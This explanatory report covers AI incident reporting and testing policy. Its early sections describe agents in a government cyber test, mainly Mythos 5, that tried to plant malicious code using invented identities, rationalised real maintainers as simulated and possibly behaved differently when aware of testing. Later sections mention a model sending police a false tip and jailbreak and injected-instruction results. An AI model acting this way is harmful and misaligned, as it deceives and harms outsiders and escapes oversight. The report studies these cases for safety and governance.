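Anthropic says it notified all the affected organisations. Its September post doesn't name them, so a government could not tell from the post whether any were in its country.

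### AISI's test in the last week of July

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Anthropic saw no coordination between agents in its own four incidents, so AISI's report gave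 other testers a new problem to watch for.

Agents misbehaved partly because of a mistake in the test. In some runs, the instructions prohibited the intended route, which made the task almost impossible. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached. It also contacted other affected parties, continued its investigation with Anthropic and OpenAI, and arranged for METR to review the case. AISI is a government body, but its account doesn't mention notifying any other government. It may have told them privately. If it didn't, a foreign institute running a similar test with open internet access would have continued for that week unaware of the danger.

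A warning could have helped AISI too. Its agents were acting against outsiders from 25 to 28 July, while Anthropic was searching its records. Two days later, Anthropic announced that the same model, Mythos 5, had attacked real systems in an earlier test. Neither organisation has said when Anthropic found that case, or whether Anthropic alerted AISI before the announcement. If Anthropic knew by 25 July, a warning might have led AISI to cut the connection or watch the runs live. AISI writes that the conduct was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", which suggests that it had no detailed warning.

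But a private warning might not have changed anything. OpenAI's announcement had been public for four days when the incident began, and AISI had still left its internet access on. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its earlier judgment about the risk of allowing that access as models improved.

### Two investigations of one attack

AISI and Anthropic then studied the worst run separately, discussed their findings and both published on 23 October. They wanted to know why Mythos 5 had kept attacking real people while writing that those people were part of the exercise.

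Both used replays, in which investigators take the record of a run up to a certain point, change something in it, and let the model continue with simulated tools. If the model then behaves differently, the change is probably the reason.

AISI started its replays just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The model was working from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They also asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone. Once they had added about four statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, including in all 25 replays with 16 statements. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

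Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, although many human programmers use them. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They think the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They treat this as a hypothesis because it rests largely on what models write about themselves.

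Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used replays from several points in the same run, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results. From early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays. That fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

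Anthropic's results suggest that this model responds to evidence of harm if the thought of harm comes early enough, whereas AISI's replays alone might suggest that it hardly responds at all. Timing may not fully explain the difference, because AISI added facts about the maintainer, while Anthropic's early edits changed the model's own reasoning. Adding AISI's facts at the points where Anthropic made its early edits would help to separate the two effects. Until somebody does this, the practical lesson for testers is to have monitoring that can stop an agent before an attack begins.

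The two investigators also had different access. Anthropic could examine its training data, while AISI could compare models from rival companies. In AISI's 100 simulated hacking challenges, the eight models differed widely in how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
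| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, while the attack rate rose across OpenAI's three models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A company studying only its own models could not have seen this contrast. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Opus 4.8 may look better than it is because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

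The second investigation was less independent of the first than it appears, because both relied on Claude models. AISI built its simulations with its own version of Petri, an auditing tool published by Anthropic, and used Claude Opus 5 to run the scenarios and classify the results. Anthropic also used a Claude model to simulate the tools in its longer replays. A blind spot shared by Claude models could therefore affect both studies. The planned METR review would add more if it used different tools.

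### Why the newer models behaved better

Both organisations found that newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. If training made the difference, the newer models are also safer for customers, but if they only recognised the test, they may still attack when they think the situation is real.

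Anthropic has some evidence for its view. It reported in September that adding more alignment exercises to its training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, though it found no single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. Evidence also supports AISI's concern. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models mentioned this much more often.

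By a rough calculation, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs for test awareness alone to explain an overall attack rate of 0.3 per cent. This assumes that it never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks in 60 per cent of runs, like Mythos 5 (1 − 0.003/0.60 = 0.995).

That seems high. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's audits, which examined the models' internal activity. Awareness of being tested affected a choice in 35 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts. At that level, the same assumptions would predict attacks in 39 per cent of runs. AISI's scenarios may be much easier to recognise as tests than Anthropic's audits, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Still, training probably explains part of the improvement.

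The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's September replication of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. In AISI's challenges, Opus 5 scored 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.3 per cent. Mythos 5.1 therefore appears less than three times safer than Mythos 5 in the developer's test, but two hundred times safer in the government's. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so their results can't be compared directly.

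The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Anthropic offers training only as a hypothesis and also warns against generalising from simulations. Anthropic is better placed to resolve it because it has the training records and can examine the model's internal activity. Governments that rely on such tests need to know how test awareness changes a model's behaviour, but cheema complains that the company's report on the later Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of this, although the share of affected transcripts had risen to 43 per cent.

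### Europe's reporting duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines that start when a company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
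|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

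If the rules apply to the Hugging Face break-in, it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. AISI's incident probably falls outside the rules because the attacks failed and apparently did no serious harm, yet it produced the most detailed public evidence of the summer. Near misses are often good sources of information about risk, and a reporting rule based on damage leaves many of them out.

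A bigger gap is that the deadlines start only when the company knows.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's malicious package | probably before early June | by 30 July | 30 July |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |

The first date is inferred from Anthropic's statement that it ran these tests before releasing its models. In the January case, the company could have met a five-day deadline in August, and the AI Office would still have gone seven months without knowing. A reporting rule can't fix this unless developers also have to search their records for incidents. The public can also be the last to learn of an incident. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about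 an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A government may sometimes learn of an incident sooner through ordinary data-protection law. Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk. If EU data-protection law covered that company, the company would normally have had 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify its national data authority. But the report would be about stolen data, and it might not reach the people who assess AI models.

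### The AI Office asks questions

In October the AI Office used its new powers to request information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying the requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name any.

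Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and Anthropic's incidents happened in pre-release tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might help the Commission in the Hugging Face case. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that reaches the internet by mistake hardly fits that definition.

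The Commission has a better argument. A company that puts a model on the European market must assess the model's serious risks, and an attack during earlier testing is relevant to that assessment. Companies must also protect the advanced models they already sell, so the Commission can ask how they contain and monitor those models. It can therefore probably demand much of the information even if the incidents themselves fall under the exemption. This argument is weakest for a research model that the company never releases.

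A report to the AI Office doesn't automatically reach authorities in London or Tokyo. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but doesn't require it to. Even inside the EU, a national authority receives the developer's report only "as appropriate".

### Washington's new duty

On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models. The Reuters story carried by The Straits Times covers this in one sentence and gives no recipient, deadline, legal basis or definition of an incident. According to the story, Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, so even a vague duty to report is a notable change.

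An American reporting rule could matter more than the European one, because most of the leading closed models come from American companies, and the rule could cover their internal tests without any argument about the European market. But if the reports go to a US agency, other governments will depend on that agency's willingness to share them. The US government had only just dropped its request that companies withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The same security argument could easily delay the release of an incident report to allies, because the report might reveal an unrepaired flaw in American software.

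A company might therefore have to report the same incident separately to Brussels and Washington, while neither told a third government whose hospital had been attacked. OpenAI offered a partial remedy in August when, according to CTech, it promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks" to improve how they run risky tests. That would help spread lessons from past incidents, but it isn't a system for urgent warnings.

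### What the signatories promised in Paris

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) addresses incident alerts directly. The country signatories on 9 November were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The company signatories were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China and the European Union did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

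The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and call rapid alerts essential. They also recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents. This covers exchanges between governments, between companies, and between the two. The Declaration is broader than the European reporting duty in that it includes "precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near misses like AISI's.

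It is much weaker on obligations. The text sets no deadline, names no contact point and doesn't define a serious incident. Governments have long had early-warning rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but for AI the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Developers commit to support evaluations by qualified independent bodies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifiers make it easy for a company to refuse an evaluator. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. That would make results easier to compare, but the text doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive, and full transcripts of an attack would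 probably count as sensitive.

Developers also commit to disclose their models' known risks and to keep a way of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. An employee could use such a channel to report an incident that a company had kept quiet. But the text doesn't specify when the channels must open or whether one government would pass such a report to another.

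Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face all signed the Declaration, so it covers most of the parties to the July incidents. If the events of the last week of July happened again, Anthropic would have a good reason to call AISI as soon as it found that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, but the Declaration would not require it to.

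## The United States and China: what each can learn about the other's models

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration, but the two governments agreed on an alert channel of their own in September 2026. Each still learns about the other country's models mostly from what the developers release. This favours the United States, because leading Chinese companies have usually published their models' weights, while leading American companies have usually kept theirs private.

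### One model to download, one to rent

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Any government can now test the model on its own computers without Moonshot finding out what the testers asked.

In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it claims rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not release the model's weights. CAISI would therefore have to test it through a service that Alibaba controls, so the company could see the questions, block the account or change the model between tests. An institute with secret questions about weapons would probably not send them.

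| What a foreign tester wants to know | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do without its refusals? | yes, by retraining the weights | only with Alibaba's help |
| Is it still the same model as last month? | yes | on Alibaba's word |
| What did the developer train it on? | no | no |
| What did the developer's own tests find? | only what Moonshot publishes | only what Alibaba publishes |
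| Does the developer have a stronger model in-house? | no | no |

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the limits of having a model's weights. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. A foreign institute can download the weights and check the score of 81, but not the 90.5, which presumably belongs to a version that Moonshot never published. Nor can it tell whether anybody still uses that version.

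Developers often disclose little else. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, which describes that model for software developers, lists the size of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Z.ai, another Beijing company, published no test results on hacking or safeguards for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Even an open-weight model's developer may withhold the weights at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) adds that the company used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. An institute that was not one of those partners had to wait for the model, much as AISI had to wait for Mythos 5.1.

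### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of tests of Chinese models.

| Models | Published | What CAISI ran | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | eight benchmarks and a censorship test | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
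| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | tests of ability and cost | about eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | nine benchmarks, plus tests of security and safeguards | 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | one benchmark and one cyber range | 32% on ExploitBench; 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones |

In its harshest report, on DeepSeek in 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

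CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, to rule out a mistake in its own set-up. It then combined the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, a model that is 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9 per cent.

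GLM-5.2 performed as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability between that of the later Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai could not have trained for.

The test of Kimi K3 shows how much a model's weights matter to testers. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI explain that they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than those for other models.

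ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, whereas the best models achieved it on about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests.

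### Whether to believe a rival's tests

When CAISI published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". CAISI's mandate uses similar language. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's newest name, the institute assesses "adversary" systems and works towards American dominance of international standards. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

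A reader in Beijing could reasonably suspect that such an institute looks for unfavorable results about Chinese models. In NIST's list of CAISI's publications, all the tests of particular models since 2025 are of Chinese models, and American models appear only for comparison. CAISI also chose to measure how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, which is a legitimate question for American users but has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

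The comparison of safeguards in the GLM-5.2 report also needs care, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and the Chinese model without any filters Z.ai may add to its own service. This is fair for someone choosing a model to download, since the filters don't come with the weights. But it may make GLM-5.2 look less safe than it is for Z.ai's own customers, and CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results.

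CAISI's numbers don't look rigged. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1 to 91.8 per cent, and it highlights the best score in each row, whichever model gets it. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI, which has no mandate to promote American technology, independently reached a similar estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails in hacking.

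The open weights are the best protection against a biased test. If CAISI had exaggerated a flaw in GLM-5.2, Z.ai or a university in Singapore could rerun the public benchmarks on the same model and report the exaggeration. They could not check CAISI's results on its private benchmarks, or its figures for Mythos Preview, which it tested with the outer safeguards off. A Chinese reader can therefore check much of what CAISI publishes about Chinese models but very little of what it publishes about the strongest American ones.

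### What Chinese institutions test and publish

China has no single counterpart to AISI or CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes its main function as representing China in international discussions. The association doesn't belong to the Network.

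Chinese regulators get information from their own companies through security assessments, which a developer has to complete before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. These assessments concentrate on forbidden content, and foreign governments don't see the files. The national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and again in 2025. It covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance rather than law.

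The work closest to AISI's comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In 2025 they published a framework with two thresholds for each danger. The "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should add safeguards and restrict use. At the "red line", the developer should stop developing or deploying the model. The framework resembles those of American companies, so an American reader can understand a Chinese result with little extra explanation.

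The laboratory then applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks. The hacking result is out of date because it predates Claude Mythos by about nine months. Concordia AI has since run a monitoring platform that compares dozens of models from Chinese, American and European companies.

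Chinese testers can include American models in such comparisons, but their access is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and no Chinese institution is publicly known to have tested a leading American model before its release or with its safeguards off. American open-weight models are available to everyone but are a poor guide to what the closed models can do. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5 per cent of the Cybench exercises, while GPT-5, released the same week in August 2025, solved 73.5 per cent.

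Claude Mythos made this gap more serious. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says the model put AI safety back on the agenda between the two governments in May 2026. Chinese officials could read what Anthropic wrote about the model and what AISI measured, but they had no way to check either. AISI's published results may therefore be the best independent evidence the Chinese government has about the strongest American models, though AISI writes them for a British audience.

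### Why distillation makes companies wary of testers

Besides the American government's objections, American developers have a commercial reason to keep Chinese testers out. Testers' access could be used for distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

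On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

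A safety test produces much the same material as distillation does. The tester sends hard questions, often with refusals switched off, and keeps the full answers. Deeper, "grey-box" access also gives the tester the probabilities of perhaps 100,000 possible next pieces of text at every step, and a student model can learn from all of them. Deeper access therefore makes a test more reliable but also makes its results more useful to a competitor.

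Another obstacle is that the tester may be a competitor. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models, so Anthropic would be inviting another developer to study Claude. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, don't sell or publish rival models.

These worries are better reasons to limit testing than to refuse it. A useful test can be small. CAISI's private test of hacking safeguards has 30 requests, far too few to train a competitive model. A developer could cap the number of questions, withhold the probabilities and keep the records on its own servers. Refusing testers also does little to stop distillers who already use ordinary or resold accounts. Trust remains difficult, because a company that has just found thousands of suspicious accounts will not easily believe that the next applicant only wants to measure risk.

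The dispute also affects how each side reads the other's results. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* quotes an April 2026 White House memo saying that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", but reports that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, at finding and exploiting real security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests, however, that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. Outsiders can test whether a Chinese model is weaker than its scores suggest, but only the developer knows how much of its ability came from another developer's model.

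### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says that unofficial meetings between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, helped prepare for the talks. The official talks then stopped for two years. Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

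Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. This aim is a promising place to start because neither government wants such people to have the models. It also doesn't require either government to reveal what its own army or companies can do.

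On 20 September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover American export controls on chips. Within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

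The United States and China published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese text and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still use "AI". The difference is harmless, but an alert system will need common definitions of harder terms, starting with "incident".

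Neither text defines one. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments also can't share incidents they don't know about. Washington didn't announce a duty for developers to report security incidents until October, and Anthropic had overlooked one of its own incidents for seven months.

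The closest thing to an agreement on sharing test information is a remark by Bessent, who said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would cover methods, but not results or access. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). That is a promise about conduct, which neither side can easily verify.

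The talks took place while the two countries were openly competing over who sets the rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the AI summits of summer 2026 as evidence of a growing split. The split was already visible in July 2025, when Washington published a plan to win the AI race and, three days later, China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Beijing gives up little by supporting cooperation as long as Chinese companies don't have to disclose their files.

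The talks could also become one more place to argue. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed over unrelated issues. Semafor reports that some sceptics expect a dialogue to backfire, and that even supporters are wary of trusting China.

### Would shared evidence slow a race?

The main argument for exchanging evidence is that each government may otherwise assume the worst about the other and neglect safety to keep up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government faces an expected loss of 2 from accidents if it rushes a new model into use and skips some safety tests. If it doesn't rush and its rival secretly has a much stronger model, it loses 10. It will rush whenever it thinks the chance of a secret lead is above 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 10 = 2.

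Now suppose that neither side has a secret lead, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other does. Both rush and risk accidents needlessly. Each may also take the other's haste as further evidence of a lead. Good evidence that neither is ahead would let both slow down.

Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI, but some of the conditions for it exist. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* warns that both governments could hesitate over safety rules "for fear of falling behind". Public claims about the gap also vary enough to mislead. An American official who believed Z.ai in June would have thought China had almost caught up, and one who remembered Lutnick's verdict might have thought there was nothing to worry about, but CAISI's measurements supported neither view.

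But if the evidence shows that the rival really is ahead, it may start a race that ignorance would have prevented. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models competing developers who can trade safety for speed, and finds that danger can increase when the teams know more about each other's abilities. In the model, a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to take risks. Evidence about a model's dangers, such as an agent that attacks outsiders, should have a better effect than evidence about who is ahead, because it gives both sides a reason to be careful.

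Disclosures can also mislead. A government that is ahead would like to look harmless, and one that is behind may like to look strong. If a rival would send a reassuring report whether or not it had a secret lead, the report contains no information and the 30 per cent estimate should stay where it is. A test that the rival can't fully control is worth more. Suppose it gives a reassuring result 95 per cent of the time when there is no lead and 30 per cent of the time when there is one. The estimate then falls to

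(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 12 per cent,

which is low enough to stop the rush in the example. This is an argument for published weights and jointly run tests over written assurances. But even these can't rule out a stronger model that the rival never submits.

Intelligence services can fill part of that gap. In 1960 American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and within about a year satellite photographs, taken without Soviet cooperation, helped to show that it was far behind. Today a satellite can show how large a data centre is, and a spy might obtain internal test results or the weights of a secret model. So the two governments probably know more about each other than they publish.

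But a photograph can't show a model's abilities, and spying is a poor way to reassure someone. If Chinese intelligence correctly concludes that an American company has no secret lead, Washington doesn't know this and can't count on Beijing's restraint. Spies also can't find what the developer has missed. Intelligence is most useful for estimating the size of a rival's programme, and much less useful for learning how its models go wrong.

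The strongest reason for secrecy is that findings about dangerous abilities can help the rival. If CAISI discovers which prompts and tools turn a mediocre hacking model into a good one, the Chinese army would be able to do the same after reading a full report. This is a good reason to withhold those details. It is a weaker reason to withhold a score alone, from which the rival learns mostly that something is possible, and hardly a reason to withhold a warning that a model has escaped its test environment in a particular way.

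A country can benefit from telling a rival about faults in the rival's models. Four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, when Moonshot could still have postponed it, AISI and CAISI published their finding that the model's safeguards allowed attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the company later published the weights. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for its next model, though the British and American test hasn't been shown to have influenced this. Criminals anywhere can download an open-weight Chinese model, so Americans benefit when its developer makes it safer.

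## Influenza samples and Chernobyl: what withheld information cost in other fields

Governments have argued about sharing risk information for much longer in public health and nuclear power than in AI. Two cases have a long enough record to show what happened when a state withheld such information and what led it to share. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad around the start of 2007. In April 1986, Soviet officials kept quiet for almost three days about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant.

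### How a swab becomes a vaccine

Flu viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that matches this year's viruses may be a poor match for next year's. To track these changes, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, coordinates a network of laboratories in about 130 countries. The laboratories test 50,000 to 150,000 samples a week, according to training slides from CDC, the US public health agency. National centres send on a small selection. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, tells them to favour viruses they can't identify and samples from serious cases and unusual outbreaks.

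The selected samples go to seven larger laboratories, which work out how the viruses have changed and which ones would make a good vaccine. Experts then meet each February to recommend strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter, and each September for the southern hemisphere's. Manufacturers need another six to nine months to make the vaccine.

A sample that arrives a week after the February meeting is therefore about a year late for the northern vaccine. Scientists first described a new variant, subclade K, in October 2025, after that winter's vaccines had reached pharmacies, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included in fall flu shots* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Nobody had withheld subclade K, but the effect on the vaccine was the same as if somebody had. In Canada the old vaccine still prevented 37 per cent of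 subclade K infections serious enough to need medical help, so a vaccine can still be useful when information is missing.

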